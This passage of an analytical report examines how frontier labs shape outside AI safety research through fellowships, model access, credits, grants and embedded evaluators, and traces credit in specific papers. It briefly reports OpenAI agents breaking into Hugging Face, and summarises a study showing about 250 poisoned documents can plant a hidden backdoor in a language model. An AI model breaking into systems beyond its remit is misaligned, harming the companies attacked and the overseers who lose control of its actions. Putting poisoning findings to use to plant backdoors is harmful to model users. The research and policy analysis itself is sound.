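| Jobs at Anthropic | Over 40% received a full-time offer | Over 35% joined full-time |

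The two columns measure different things, so the table doesn't necessarily show a decline. The 80% describes "previous cohorts", which were then a small number of people who had mostly had time to finish. The 65% seems to describe everyone who has taken part, including people who finished recently or may still be at work. "Produced papers" could also include unpublished drafts, while "published work" could include software or a blog post.

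A fellowship's publication rate can depend a lot on which cohorts are counted. In an invented example, 48 of the 60 fellows in the earlier cohorts (80%) produced papers, and 130 of all 200 fellows have published by now. That means 82 of the 140 later fellows have published, or 59%. The later fellows might have been less productive, or they might just have had less time.

In the one comparable record, the share of fellows who have published depends heavily on how long ago they took part. MATS surveyed its former fellows in the third quarter of 2025. Among respondents from its two newest cohorts, 40% and 33% had published something since the programme. In the seven cohorts before them, the share ranged from 64% to 100%.

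The 65% is also a share of fellows, about 130 people out of 200, and can't be converted into a number of papers. Anthropic's call for 2026 describes three past projects and names two fellows for each. If that were typical and each pair wrote one paper, there would be about 65 papers. If fellows mostly worked alone, or if pairs wrote two papers as Hägele and Gema did, there could be well over a hundred. Adding "130 fellows' papers" to Anthropic's total would probably count many papers twice.

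The job figures changed similarly, from the fellows who received an offer to those who accepted one. Some fellows presumably declined, so the second figure would be lower even if Anthropic had made offers at the same rate.

With a hiring rate above a third, some fellows have probably become Anthropic employees before their papers appeared, so first-author counting can credit Anthropic with work they did as outsiders. Fellows who want a job there also have some reason to choose the project a mentor likes best, or to soften a result that embarrasses the company. Anthropic's call for 2026 lists interest in a full-time role there among the signs that someone is a good fit. There is no evidence that fellows have changed their work for this reason, but the incentive makes the hiring rate relevant when judging their independence.

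### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In April, OpenAI (2026) announced a similar programme, the OpenAI Safety Fellowship, as a pilot running from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Fellows get a stipend, computing support, credits for OpenAI's paid service and OpenAI mentors. OpenAI expects them to produce a substantial output by the end, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. Exame's *OpenAI lança programa de bolsas para engenheiros e pesquisadores* (2026) puts the stipend at $3,850 a week and the computing support at up to $15,000 a month, the same amounts Anthropic offers.

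OpenAI is stricter than Anthropic about access, because it says that fellows will not be able to use its internal systems. If it keeps to that, another funder could in principle have paid for any experiment in a fellow's paper, and the paper depends on OpenAI only for money and mentoring.

OpenAI describes the research as "independent", but its announcement doesn't specify who chooses the projects. OpenAI lists priority areas, including the oversight of AI agents and misuse in high-severity domains, and Exame reports that mentors interviewed applicants who got far enough in the selection process. The first fellows are still at work, so there is no body of papers to check this against.

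OpenAI and Anthropic fellows may share a building. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026) describes Constellation, which provides the OpenAI fellows' workspace in Berkeley, as a non-profit that supports AI safety research. Constellation also handles applications and interviews for Anthropic's programme and runs its fellows' Berkeley workspace. If a paper lists Constellation as an affiliation, a reader can't tell from that which lab paid, if any.

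Google DeepMind seems to have no safety fellowship of this kind. In June 2026 it and several other funders announced a grant programme, worth up to $10 million, for research on the safety of many interacting AI systems (Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026)). Its researchers mentor newcomers through other organisations' schemes, so its help is harder to find than Anthropic's. In a paper, a newcomer supported by Anthropic can list a fellowship with the company's name in it, while one supervised by Google DeepMind researchers will more likely list MATS or a university.

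### MATS

MATS, a non-profit, is the largest of the mentorship schemes. When recruiting for summer 2026, it said it had supported 446 fellows over four years, with more than 100 mentors, and that fellows had co-authored over 150 papers. That is about one paper for every three fellows, though many of the 446 had only recently finished. Co-authorship is also a looser criterion than the one used to count the 48 conference papers that MATS led.

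For summer 2026, MATS offered fellows a 12-week program with a $15,000 stipend, a $12,000 computing budget, housing, meals and a research manager. About 75% of fellows continue into an extension of 6 to 12 months, which MATS also funds. A typical fellow therefore does most of their research during the extension, so whoever funds it pays for most of the work on any resulting paper.

Philanthropists seem to pay for much of this mentorship. Ryan Kidd, answering for MATS, called the programme "well-funded by Coefficient Giving", the grant-maker formerly named Open Philanthropy, which often appeared in the acknowledgements of conference papers. Longterm Wiki (2026) records that the same funder gave AI Safety Support $709,567 in October 2024 for an extension of the MATS programme.

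Fellows mentored by MATS's Anthropic stream, a group of Anthropic researchers, often receive money afterwards to finish their projects. MATS's *Anthropic* page does not make clear who provides this money, but it may be Anthropic. If so, some papers begin with philanthropic funding and end with a lab's, and a fellow who thanks only the first funder omits the lab's support.

#### Who chooses the fellows and the projects

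About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026, and about 120 received offers. MATS screened and scored the applications with a language model, then let roughly the top 600 apply to particular mentors. Each group of mentors ranked its own applicants. So although MATS pays the fellows, lab staff who serve as mentors have a large say in who is chosen.

The Anthropic stream begins with a session in which staff pitch projects. Fellows have about a week to try out the ideas before they submit their preferences. From the second week, MATS assigns the projects, and whoever pitched a project becomes its primary mentor. Fellows may pitch their own ideas, but the rule about primary mentors suggests that projects usually start from the staff's ideas.

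If a paper came out of this stream and has no contribution statement, the fellow's primary mentor probably proposed the project. The fellow may then have changed it a great deal, so we can infer little about how the idea developed.

MATS's *Google DeepMind* page describes something similar in London. The mentors there offer a long list of projects, and applicants don't have to like all of them. One project is to build a test environment for defences against data poisoning (planting harmful examples in a model's training data).

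The Anthropic stream lists eleven mentors. Anthropic's call for its own 2026 fellows also names nine of them as potential mentors, including Ethan Perez, Samuel Marks and Nicholas Carlini. One of the nine, Sam Bowman, is on leave from a professorship at New York University. Two newcomers could therefore work with the same Anthropic researcher on related questions, one as an Anthropic fellow and one through MATS. The conference count would probably assign their papers to different organisations, even though the researcher had the same role in both.

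MATS doesn't publish the share of its mentors who work at labs. Three of the eleven organisations it names as supplying mentors are frontier labs, but some organisations may supply one mentor and others ten. The eleven mentors in the Anthropic stream would be around a tenth of a cohort of about 100, and mentors from Google DeepMind and OpenAI would add to that. Even an exact share of mentors wouldn't give the share of fellows who work under lab staff, because some mentors take several fellows and others take one.

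### Schemes further from the labs

Constellation runs the Astra Fellowship in Berkeley for people moving into full-time safety work or founding organisations. Larkin's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) describes it as a five-month programme paying $8,400 a month. Kidd says that former MATS staff refounded Astra and that others from MATS went on to manage Anthropic's outside safety partnerships, so staff move between these programmes much as researchers do.

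Pivotal Research runs a nine-week scheme in London with mentors from Google DeepMind, the UK's AI Security Institute, the non-profit Redwood Research and others. Strong projects can get up to six more months of funding, mentoring and workspace. Some Pivotal fellows may not have a mentor from an AI lab, so the scheme's name on a paper doesn't by itself establish that a lab was involved.

Some programmes let the researcher choose the question. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track* lets newcomers to AI governance do independent research on a topic of their choice, with a supervisor. MATS now also runs a residency of 6 to 24 months for up to 30 people a year, with a salary of $155,000 to $285,000. Larkin says residents pursue their own research agendas with a high degree of independence, and lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the organisations that supply advisers. Even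 if a resident thanked an adviser from each of the three labs, the resident's paper could be less a lab's work than a paper by a MATS fellow who picked a project from a mentor's list.

### Lab research by outsiders, or outside research with a subsidy

| Programme | Who pays | Who proposes the project | Who supervises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fellows | Anthropic | Mostly Anthropic staff | Anthropic staff |
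| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | OpenAI | Not stated | OpenAI staff |
| MATS, Anthropic stream | MATS, perhaps others later | Mostly Anthropic staff | Anthropic staff |
| MATS, Google DeepMind stream | MATS | Google DeepMind staff | Google DeepMind staff |
| MATS Residency | MATS | The resident | Nobody closely, with advisers from several organisations |

Someone who reads the table from right to left could conclude that most fellows' papers are the labs' research, done by people the labs don't employ. The lab's staff choose the fellow, suggest a question based on the lab's priorities, and guide the work. Companies often hire contractors on these terms, and nobody says the contractors' work came from outside. The hiring rate also supports this view, since a programme that hires more than a third of its participants resembles a long job trial.

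Unlike contractors' work, which belongs to the client, fellows' work is supposed to be public. Fellows run the experiments, usually write the first draft, and are listed as first authors. Most could have run the same experiments with a philanthropist's money, since they use models that anyone can rent or download. They also take their skills with them when they leave. More than half of Anthropic's past fellows didn't join the company, and Anthropic says it has helped many of them into safety jobs elsewhere. MATS says around 10% of its alumni have co-founded organisations. On this view, the labs are subsidising outside research and getting some useful papers in return.

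Anthropic aims for its fellows to produce public work, but that aim doesn't give them a right to publish over a mentor's objections. Up to 35% of its fellows have published nothing from their fellowship so far. Some must still be writing and some projects must have failed, but outsiders can't tell whether any stopped because the lab disliked the result.

A better way to choose between the two views is to ask which contribution would be hardest to replace. Larkin cites a May 2026 roadmap that put the acceptance rate of Anthropic's programme near 1.6%, or about 32 places for more than 2,000 applications. If one fellow had declined, another good candidate would probably have been available. The money also seems replaceable, because MATS uses largely philanthropic funds to support fellows under many of the same Anthropic mentors. The mentors' time and ideas are harder to replace. Without them,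 a fellow with the same talent and budget would probably have done different research, perhaps just as good.

The stipend is the easiest tie to look for, but it may be the least informative. If a lab employee proposed a project and supervised it every week, the lab has a strong claim to have shaped the paper, whether the lab or a charity paid the fellow. By this test, MATS papers from the Anthropic stream are about as close to the lab as papers by Anthropic's own fellows, although the printed affiliations suggest a much bigger difference. Papers by GovAI fellows and MATS residents are outside work on any reasonable reading, whoever advises them.

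Crediting the labs with all the MATS papers that had lab mentors would be the opposite error, because it would hide the fellows, who did most of the work. For these papers, it is better to record separately where the question came from and who did the work than to name one owner.

### What the programmes' own figures can and can't establish

A programme's organisers know who took part, so their totals are probably accurate, but they also choose which figures to advertise and how to describe them. Kidd wrote that 80% of MATS alumni from before 2025 work on AI safety. In its call for summer 2026, MATS wrote that about 80% of alumni do, without giving a date. Both may be true, but the first figure leaves out recent alumni, who might still have been looking for work, and readers can't tell whether the second does too.

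The MATS alumni survey was voluntary and had 123 respondents, compared with the 446 fellows that MATS reported a few months later. MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond and treats the results as an upper limit on the programme's effect.

The survey is especially unreliable on how many fellows go to labs, which is the question that matters most here. The frontier-lab column in the table of results by cohort implies that about 86 of 106 respondents worked at one, including all 18 from the newest cohort. But MATS writes in its commentary that, depending on the cohort, 50% to 80% or more worked at safety organisations of any kind, non-profit or commercial. Both can be right only if the frontier-lab column counts more than jobs at labs. Until MATS explains the difference, the survey can't be used reliably to estimate how many fellows the labs hire from the scheme.

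Respondents most often said that MATS had given them better research or technical skills (32 mentions), followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from a mentor (21). According to the commentary, connections and CVs dominated and people named skills less often, but this is true only if the other answers are added together. The mentor's reference bears on credit because, when the mentor works at a lab, part of what the fellow gains comes from the lab's name. These are people's opinions about their own careers, and they can't be used to separate what the mentor gave from what MATS gave.

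Figures like these cannot show what the fellows would have done otherwise, because programmes that accept a few per cent of applicants pick people who might have written good papers anyway. MATS has the data to compare people it narrowly accepted with people it narrowly turned down, since its mentors rank applicants and put the lower-ranked ones on a waiting list. It would need to pool several cohorts, because each has about 120 offers spread over many groups of mentors. Some people on the waiting list will also have joined another programme, which would complicate the comparison.

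A plain list of projects would be easier to produce and might help more with assigning credit. Anthropic's call for 2026 gives something close to this for three example projects. It credits the project on subliminal learning to Alex Cloud, Minh Le and others, with mentors "including Samuel Marks and Owain Evans". Marks works at Anthropic, but Evans runs Truthful AI, a separate non-profit, so the credit line shows outside help that the programme's name alone would not. If every programme published such a line for each project, along with the dates, the funder and the person who proposed it, analysts could stop guessing who deserves credit for most fellows' papers.

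## Model access, computing credits and grants

A lab can also help outside researchers without mentoring them, by giving them access to a model, paying for their computing or contributing to a grant fund. How much credit the lab should get for this help depends on what the researchers could have done without it and on what the lab could take back.

### The ladder of access

Outside researchers can work with a lab's models in ways that range from downloading a copy to working inside the company. The arrangements lower in the table let them run experiments that few others can, but also give the lab more ways to stop the work.

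| Kind of access | What the lab can withdraw or veto | Could another supplier replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights (a model's trained parameters, free to download) | Nothing, once the researcher has a copy | Usually, and a copy needs no further supply |
| Ordinary paid service | The account, the price, the model version | Yes, unless the study is about that lab's model |
| Free credits | The gift, and everything in the row above | Yes, with a small grant |
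| Fine-tuning through the lab's service | The service, and the kinds of training it permits | Often, with an open model |
| Raised limits or relaxed safeguards | The exemption | Partly, with an open model |
| Unreleased models | All access, sometimes without notice | No |
| Work inside the lab | Entry, some information, sometimes parts of the text | No |

Some frontier labs also release open-weight models, such as OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemma. Once a researcher has downloaded a copy, neither company can stop them from using it.

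Paid access is less reliable. According to *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026), a guide for political scientists, companies don't guarantee that a model will behave the same from one version to the next, and they can change its price or retire it during a project. Anthropic lets researchers apply to use certain retired models at the normal price, so whether anyone can repeat an old experiment on Claude depends partly on Anthropic.

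A customer can also lose their account. OpenAI holds safety researchers to the same usage policies as everyone else, and those who think they were suspended by mistake can appeal to OpenAI. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding third-party AI research* says many researchers had to choose between waiting for an access programme that didn't reply and breaking a company's rules in good faith, at the risk of losing their accounts. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommended stable model versions and a "safe harbour", a promise not to punish good-faith testing.

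Fine-tuning is easier without a lab's help. Anthropic offers it only as a preview through Amazon's cloud, not through its own service. Scientists mostly fine-tune open models. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* found that 40% of the papers that adopted an open model customised it, compared with 18% for closed models.

Relaxed safeguards matter to researchers who try to make a model produce dangerous output, because usage policies generally forbid this. Anthropic gives members of its access scheme no exemption. But a researcher who already works closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that employee to start an internal approval process, and if it succeeds, Anthropic marks the account as exempt. This tie would be easy to miss in the resulting paper, because the employee may be neither an author nor named in the acknowledgements. A researcher without such a contact might have lost their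 account for running the same experiment.

OpenAI's formal program for biology, described in *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, offers a less restricted service to vetted institutions that have contracts with OpenAI. Under the terms in *Trusted access for biology research*, OpenAI can change the rules by posting an update. An open model is only a partial substitute. Researchers can remove its safeguards and study what it will do without them, but they can't use it to learn how well OpenAI's safeguards hold.

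For unreleased models, the clearest public terms are OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024), which it wrote when inviting safety researchers to try forthcoming models, including o3-mini. OpenAI allowed only safety research, could read the prompts and answers to enforce the terms, and could end access without notice. It also banned using the outputs to train another model. That ban would have ruled out a subliminal learning study, in which one model trains on data that another produced.

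### What the free credits are worth

OpenAI and Anthropic both give outside researchers free use of their paid services. OpenAI gives up to $1,000, valid for a year, for any of its publicly available models. According to Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026), its usual award is also $1,000, with more in rare cases, and covers only its standard models. Either amount is less than the $1,250 weekly stipend for MATS fellows, who are newcomers to the field, in summer 2026.

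OpenAI reviews applications four times a year and Anthropic once a month. Anthropic supports only safety and alignment work that it considers high priority, while OpenAI's preferred topics also include fairness and effects on society. OpenAI accepts people at research organisations and non-profits. According to its *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, the credits stay with the institution named in the application, so a student who changes university has to apply again.

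Anthropic sometimes gets thousands of applications for credits in a week and doesn't explain rejections, though it reminds applicants that they can buy the same service immediately. So if a study needs $1,000 of computing and the researcher has any other money, the lab's credits make almost no difference to whether the study happens. A researcher with no other money may depend on the credits completely, and OpenAI says it particularly wants to help people with limited means.

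An analyst who applies the any-tie rule to acknowledgements should therefore record credits separately from other ties.

### Grants and pooled funds

Labs have given larger sums as grants, often together with other funders. In December 2023, OpenAI announced *Superalignment Fast Grants*, a $10 million programme run with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, for research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Grants ranged from $100,000 to $2 million. Graduate students could get $150,000 for a year, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs.

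OpenAI preferred to pay the students' computing money to them directly instead of through their universities, so it may not appear in university grant records. OpenAI also invited grant winners to an online workspace with its researchers and planned office hours with them. It may therefore have contributed ideas as well as money to some of these papers.

A commenter on the forum page *OpenAI's superalignment team has opened fast grants* said that at least half the money came from Schmidt's philanthropy, though OpenAI publicised and ran the programme. If so, counting all the grants as OpenAI's would credit it with money it didn't provide.

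The AI Safety Fund raises the same problem with more funders. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founding members are Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, set up the fund in October 2023. According to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, those four companies and several philanthropists, including Jaan Tallinn, contributed more than $10 million. The independent Meridian Institute ran the fund until 2025. The Forum took over after Meridian announced in June of that year that it was closing, so the labs' own association now manages a fund that was supposed to be independent of them.

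The fund's latest grants, listed in the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, went to 11 of over 100 applicants in December 2025 and totalled more than $5 million. The recipients include the University of Toronto, the evaluators Apollo Research and FAR.AI, and two groups that now also review Anthropic's models, SecureBio and Faculty. Meridian was still in charge when the call for proposals went out in late 2024. The Forum describes the selection as rigorous but doesn't say who made it.

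The Frontier Model Forum also takes some credit for the results. In *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges*, it says it supported SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which measures whether a model could help somebody do dangerous work with viruses. The Forum did support the test, but SecureBio built it, and part of the fund's money came from philanthropists.

#### OpenAI's fifth of the Alignment Project

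The largest shared fund is the Alignment Project, which the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched in July 2025 with over £15 million. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists among the backers Anthropic, Schmidt Sciences and Amazon's cloud business, which offered up to £5 million in credits. Anthropic contributed computing, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. OpenAI and Microsoft joined later, and the total reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

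UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes how the institute chose 60 projects from more than 800 applications. Its staff shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals. OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money did not influence this process and only allowed more of the approved projects to be funded.

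OpenAI gave about 21% of the money, so one could credit it with about a fifth of each project. But if its money only let the institute fund more projects, its contribution is the projects that would otherwise have gone unfunded, which is about 12 of the 60 at the average of £450,000 each. Both methods give the same total, but nobody outside the institute can say which 12 projects those are. Under the any-tie rule, all 60 projects are tied to OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

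Labs had some involvement in the project beyond funding. The UK government lists Sydney Levine, a Google DeepMind scientist, on the advisory board, along with Zico Kolter, whom it describes as a professor at Carnegie Mellon. Kolter is also on OpenAI's board, as Transformer reports, but the government's list does not mention this. Neither the advisory board's role in choosing projects nor OpenAI's later grant gives reason to think he favoured the company.

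Governments can also stop funding. UK AISI at first expected to open another funding round in the summer of 2026, but *The Alignment Project* now says that a similar programme is unlikely this year.

### Who can hold up a paper

Clauses that let a lab review a paper before publication are rare in the public terms of these schemes. OpenAI expected its Superalignment grantees to send a short email every quarter and to make their results public at the end. Its early-access terms for unreleased models contain no clause on publication, although they supplement a general business contract. In its *Sharing & publication policy*, OpenAI welcomes research on its paid service, including the service's weaknesses, but says it may "take appropriate actions" over papers about security or misuse. In an older copy of the policy, OpenAI invited researchers to give it advance notice, though this was "not required".

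Those "appropriate actions" are meant to protect users, which could mean fixing a flaw before many people learn about it. But OpenAI doesn't define them, and someone about to publish an embarrassing jailbreak might reasonably wonder if they include closing their account.

Publicity terms can also affect who seems to deserve credit. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity grant program terms*, applicants keep the intellectual property in their proposals, but OpenAI may use their names and project descriptions in its promotional material. Winners may use OpenAI's name only to mention the award, unless OpenAI approves other uses. Readers may therefore first hear about a project from the company that funded it.

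Strauss and colleagues are much gloomier about academic partnerships, which they say typically involve tightly limited access and require the company's approval to publish, but they name no specific agreement. They could still be right, because the public terms are for schemes open to many applicants, and a lab would be more likely to ask for control in a private contract that gives a few people something sensitive. If so, readers are least likely to see the terms for the papers a lab controls most.

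### Evaluators inside the labs

Outside evaluators need the most from a lab because they often study things the lab doesn't sell. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and investigates incidents, reported in August 2026 on how OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, METR proposes investigating such incidents by reading the transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour. A lab controls all three, so METR can do this work only with the lab's permission.

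In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea. Anthropic announced the first detailed terms on 15 October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees now have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models.

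Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require METR to remove information in narrow, predefined categories, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. Evaluators with less access can have similar rights to publish, but those at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels carry out narrow investigations and need approval before publishing. SecureBio is at that level, reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

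Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports four conditions that Anthropic sets for good outside evaluation: expertise, financial and operational independence, sufficient access, and freedom to publish without prior restriction. Evaluators who need approval to publish don't meet the last condition. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio wider rights after the current review. Until then, a favourable review from SecureBio is weaker evidence than the same review from METR, however good the work, because readers can't know whether an unfavourable one would have been published.

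Evaluators' independence is also a problem when the lab pays them. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly to have its AI business, Faculty, evaluate Anthropic's models. The two companies already run a joint business group, and a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess. Anthropic is also discussing trials with non-profits that would pay for the work themselves.

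Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison is flattering, since a bank can't choose its regulator or negotiate what the regulator may publish. Reuters reported the same week that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared that findings would leak trade secrets. It also reported that Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

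OpenAI has also pledged to embed evaluators but was still finalising contracts in October. By then it had dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Either way, evaluators rely on employees who are willing to talk, and METR has asked labs to allow private interviews with staff.

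A METR report on Anthropic is METR's work, and Anthropic should get no credit for writing it. But the report exists only because Anthropic gave METR access and decided what it could examine. Readers need to know the limits on that access to judge the report's independence, and METR has asked labs to be open about them.

### How often researchers rely on closed models

Few papers need this sort of permission, but many depend on a model that a company controls. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million scientific articles and used trained classifiers to find 157,446 whose research used a large language model. The articles date from January 2023 to June 2026 and come from every field.

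Dunivin grouped the models into families, such as GPT or Claude. Some papers used only one family, usually for a particular task, and others used several, usually to compare them. Among papers that used only one, GPT's share fell from 81% in 2023 to 44% in the first half of 2026. Gemini had 6% and Claude 4%, so just over half of these recent papers still relied on a closed model from one of the three main labs. Open-weight families accounted for 44%.

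Comparison papers depend less on labs' services, since 87% of them included at least one open-weight model family in 2026. Across both kinds of paper, Dunivin's counts imply that about 28% of the 2026 papers used only closed models. The other 72% could still run at least part of their experiments if every lab shut down its service.

That doesn't fit easily with *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, in which 78% of the models that scientists had adopted since 2019 were open. But that study stops in 2024, and most of the use it counted was of vision models, many of them small and old. It also found that the use of closed models grew 423% a year from 2020 to 2023, against 24% for open ones. Nobody seems to have made such a count for safety papers alone. The share that depends on closed models could be higher there, because safety researchers often want to study the products people use.

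Researchers can use an open model instead of a closed one when they need a tool, for instance to sort documents. Safety researchers can also use one to study something that many models do, such as picking up a trait from training data. But they can't use it to learn how Claude or GPT behaves, and it may lack abilities that only the strongest models have. OpenAI says that work which needs frontier models and a lot of computing is "often difficult for independent researchers to explore".

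Replacing a closed model with an open-weight one sometimes improves the science. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, argue that many conclusions rest on assumptions that researchers can check only with information currently available for open-weight models. A lab's help can therefore be worth less than it looks. But many of the replacement models come from China. Qwen, a Chinese family, appeared in 22% of the 2026 papers that used a single model family, while Meta's Llama fell to 9%. Researchers who want to avoid depending on an American lab may end up depending on a Chinese one for new models, though they can keep using the copies they already have.

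### Is a model like a microscope?

Biomedical researchers don't share credit with the manufacturers of the microscopes they buy, even though about 36% of biomedical studies use microscopy. By the same reasoning, a safety researcher who pays for Claude owes Anthropic no credit. Counting papers that use paid access as dependent on the lab would make almost every modern study dependent on some company.

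The usual objection to comparing model access with a microscope is that a microscope maker doesn't care what the cells look like. Anthropic does care whether a study finds that Claude deceives its users, because it sells Claude. Anthropic also runs Claude on its own computers, where it can change the model, retire it or close the researcher's account, while someone who has bought a microscope can keep using it even after upsetting its maker.

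The reply is sound as far as it goes, but it is about independence rather than credit. Suppose a group tests car safety by buying cars from dealers and crashing them. The manufacturer is both the supplier and the subject, and it would like a good result. People don't call the crash tests the manufacturer's research, and the group is more independent because it bought the cars instead of borrowing them. A researcher who pays for Claude is in much the same position, except that Anthropic can still change the model after the researcher has paid.

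When dividing credit, it is better to compare what a lab did for a study with what it does for any paying customer than to ask whether the study could exist without the lab. There would be no Claude to study without Anthropic, so the second test would give Anthropic credit for every paper about Claude, including those that criticize it. On the first test, a lab contributes nothing by selling its ordinary service, a little by giving $1,000 of credits, and a lot by exempting an account from its rules or giving access to an unreleased model.

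If a lab enforced its rules selectively, suspending critical researchers and leaving friendly ones alone, the difference between buying and borrowing access could disappear, because ordinary access would depend on the lab's favour. The public terms contain no evidence that this happens, but they let the company judge its own cases. An outside appeals body would make the microscope comparison much stronger.

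### When credits pay for labour

Computing credits used to buy only answers from the model under study or help with small tasks such as labelling text, but they can now buy research work. Chen and colleagues, for example, had AI agents devise training methods, which a junior researcher might otherwise have done. A grant of credits can therefore be more like lending a research assistant than donating equipment. Anthropic's fellows get computing budgets nearly as large as their pay.

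The change makes credits both more valuable and easier to replace. An outside researcher who studies Claude needs Claude, but can use any company's model to write the code. Rival labs sell similar assistants, and open models can do some of the work. If a lab offers to pay for the assistant, another funder could pay for one instead. The lab has some leverage over the project only if its assistant is much better than the others, or if the usage policy stops the agent from doing what the study requires.

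No lab seems to have set up a scheme in 2026 specifically to supply outside safety researchers with AI labour. In July, OpenAI offered free ChatGPT to 100,000 academics, but Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) reports that it aimed the offer at mathematics and the sciences, not at people who study AI. Safety researchers have to use general credits, which OpenAI gives to its fellows and the Alignment Project can add to its grants. Anthropic's $1,000 in credits works only through its API, not in the Claude app, so a researcher who wants an agent has to connect one.

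Contribution statements are not yet suited to research done by AI agents. If a lab's computing credits pay for an agent that runs most of the experiments, a CRediT statement may list the person who obtained the credits under "resources" and the people who supervised the agent under "investigation". Readers can't tell from these entries how much of the work the agent did, or that a lab paid for it.

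The value of donated credits is also hard to measure. A researcher who would otherwise have bought $10,000 of credits at list price saves $10,000. The lab spends only what it costs to provide the computing, which is probably less, and labs don't publish that figure. List price is therefore the right measure of what the researcher gained, but it probably overstates what the lab gave up.

The microscope comparison is weakest when the assistant and the subject are the same model. A researcher might use Claude to write the tests for a study of Claude's honesty, run them and summarise the results. If the model misjudges its own answers, the error could affect every stage, even if nobody at Anthropic did anything wrong. A person or another company's model could check a sample of the work, which would catch some of these errors, but few $1,000 awards would cover the cost.

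## Individual papers traced through their contributors and resources

Four papers from October 2025 to April 2026 can be traced author by author, as far as their authors disclosed who did what and with which resources. Anthropic took part in all four. Its staff ran the main experiments for one led by a government institute, sponsored and supervised two fellows on another, helped advise a newcomer from MATS on a third, and let a government team test an unreleased model for the fourth.

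Each of these papers has a tie to Anthropic and enough detail to make it clear, so they aren't a random sample. They can show how a paper gets the wrong label but not how often that happens. They also can't be used to draw conclusions about papers involving OpenAI or Google DeepMind, whose staff may work with outsiders on different terms.

### A government-led paper with a lab's experiments at its centre

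Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that about 250 malicious documents in the training data can plant a hidden behaviour in a language model, even when the model is twenty times larger and trained on twenty times more clean text.

Six of the 13 authors work at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Four list UK AISI, and two of those also list the University of Oxford. The other three list Anthropic, and one of them, Javier Rando, also lists ETH Zurich. The first author, Alexandra Souly, is at UK AISI. Judging by its first page, the paper looks like British public-sector work with some help from a lab.

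According to the contribution statement, however, Ed Chapman of the Turing Institute and Xander Davies of UK AISI ran the experiments that led to the core hypothesis. Davies and Robert Kirk, also of UK AISI, led the project, and Kirk led the writing. Souly designed and ran most of the later experiments, but Rando designed and ran the main ones, with advice from Nicholas Carlini and Erik Jones of Anthropic.

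The claim in the paper's title depends on those main experiments. Rando trained 72 models from scratch, on a total of about 5.2 trillion tokens (pieces of words), judging by the sizes given in the paper. Souly mostly continued training an existing open model, because full training runs cost so much. So outsiders had the idea and ran the project, and a lab researcher carried out its most expensive test.

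It isn't clear whose computers Rando used for the central result. In the acknowledgements, the team credits Baskerville, a supercomputer in Birmingham, with the work on the open model. They also credit Isambard-AI, a national machine in Bristol, but don't say which experiments used it. If Anthropic supplied the computing for the central result, that result depended heavily on the lab. If the team used Isambard-AI, Anthropic mainly contributed three people's time and skill, which would be easier to replace.

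Rando's two affiliations leave a smaller uncertainty. He may have held both posts at once or moved from Zurich to Anthropic during the project. If he ran the experiments before he moved, they were outside work that Anthropic staff advised on.

Fractional counting gives Anthropic

$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2} + 1 + 1}{13} = 0.19,$$

with Rando split between his two employers, or 3/13 = 0.23 if he counts entirely for Anthropic. The contribution statement gives a similar answer if we treat it as five equal roles (the early experiments, the main experiments, the later experiments, project leadership and writing) and give Anthropic the main experiments. That makes 1/5, or 0.20. If the main experiments count three times as much as anything else, Anthropic gets 3/7, or 0.43. That weight seems defensible for the experiments that gave the paper its title, but so does a heavy weight for the idea, which came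 from outside.

The team also repeated some of its experiments by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service. Any customer could have done this, so OpenAI earns no credit for those experiments.

### Two fellows and their sponsor

As noted earlier, *The Hot Mess of AI* can be counted as either lab or outside work. It found that models' errors become less consistent the longer the models reason. Of its five authors, two are Anthropic fellows who also list universities, two are Anthropic staff, and the fifth, Henry Sleight, lists Constellation.

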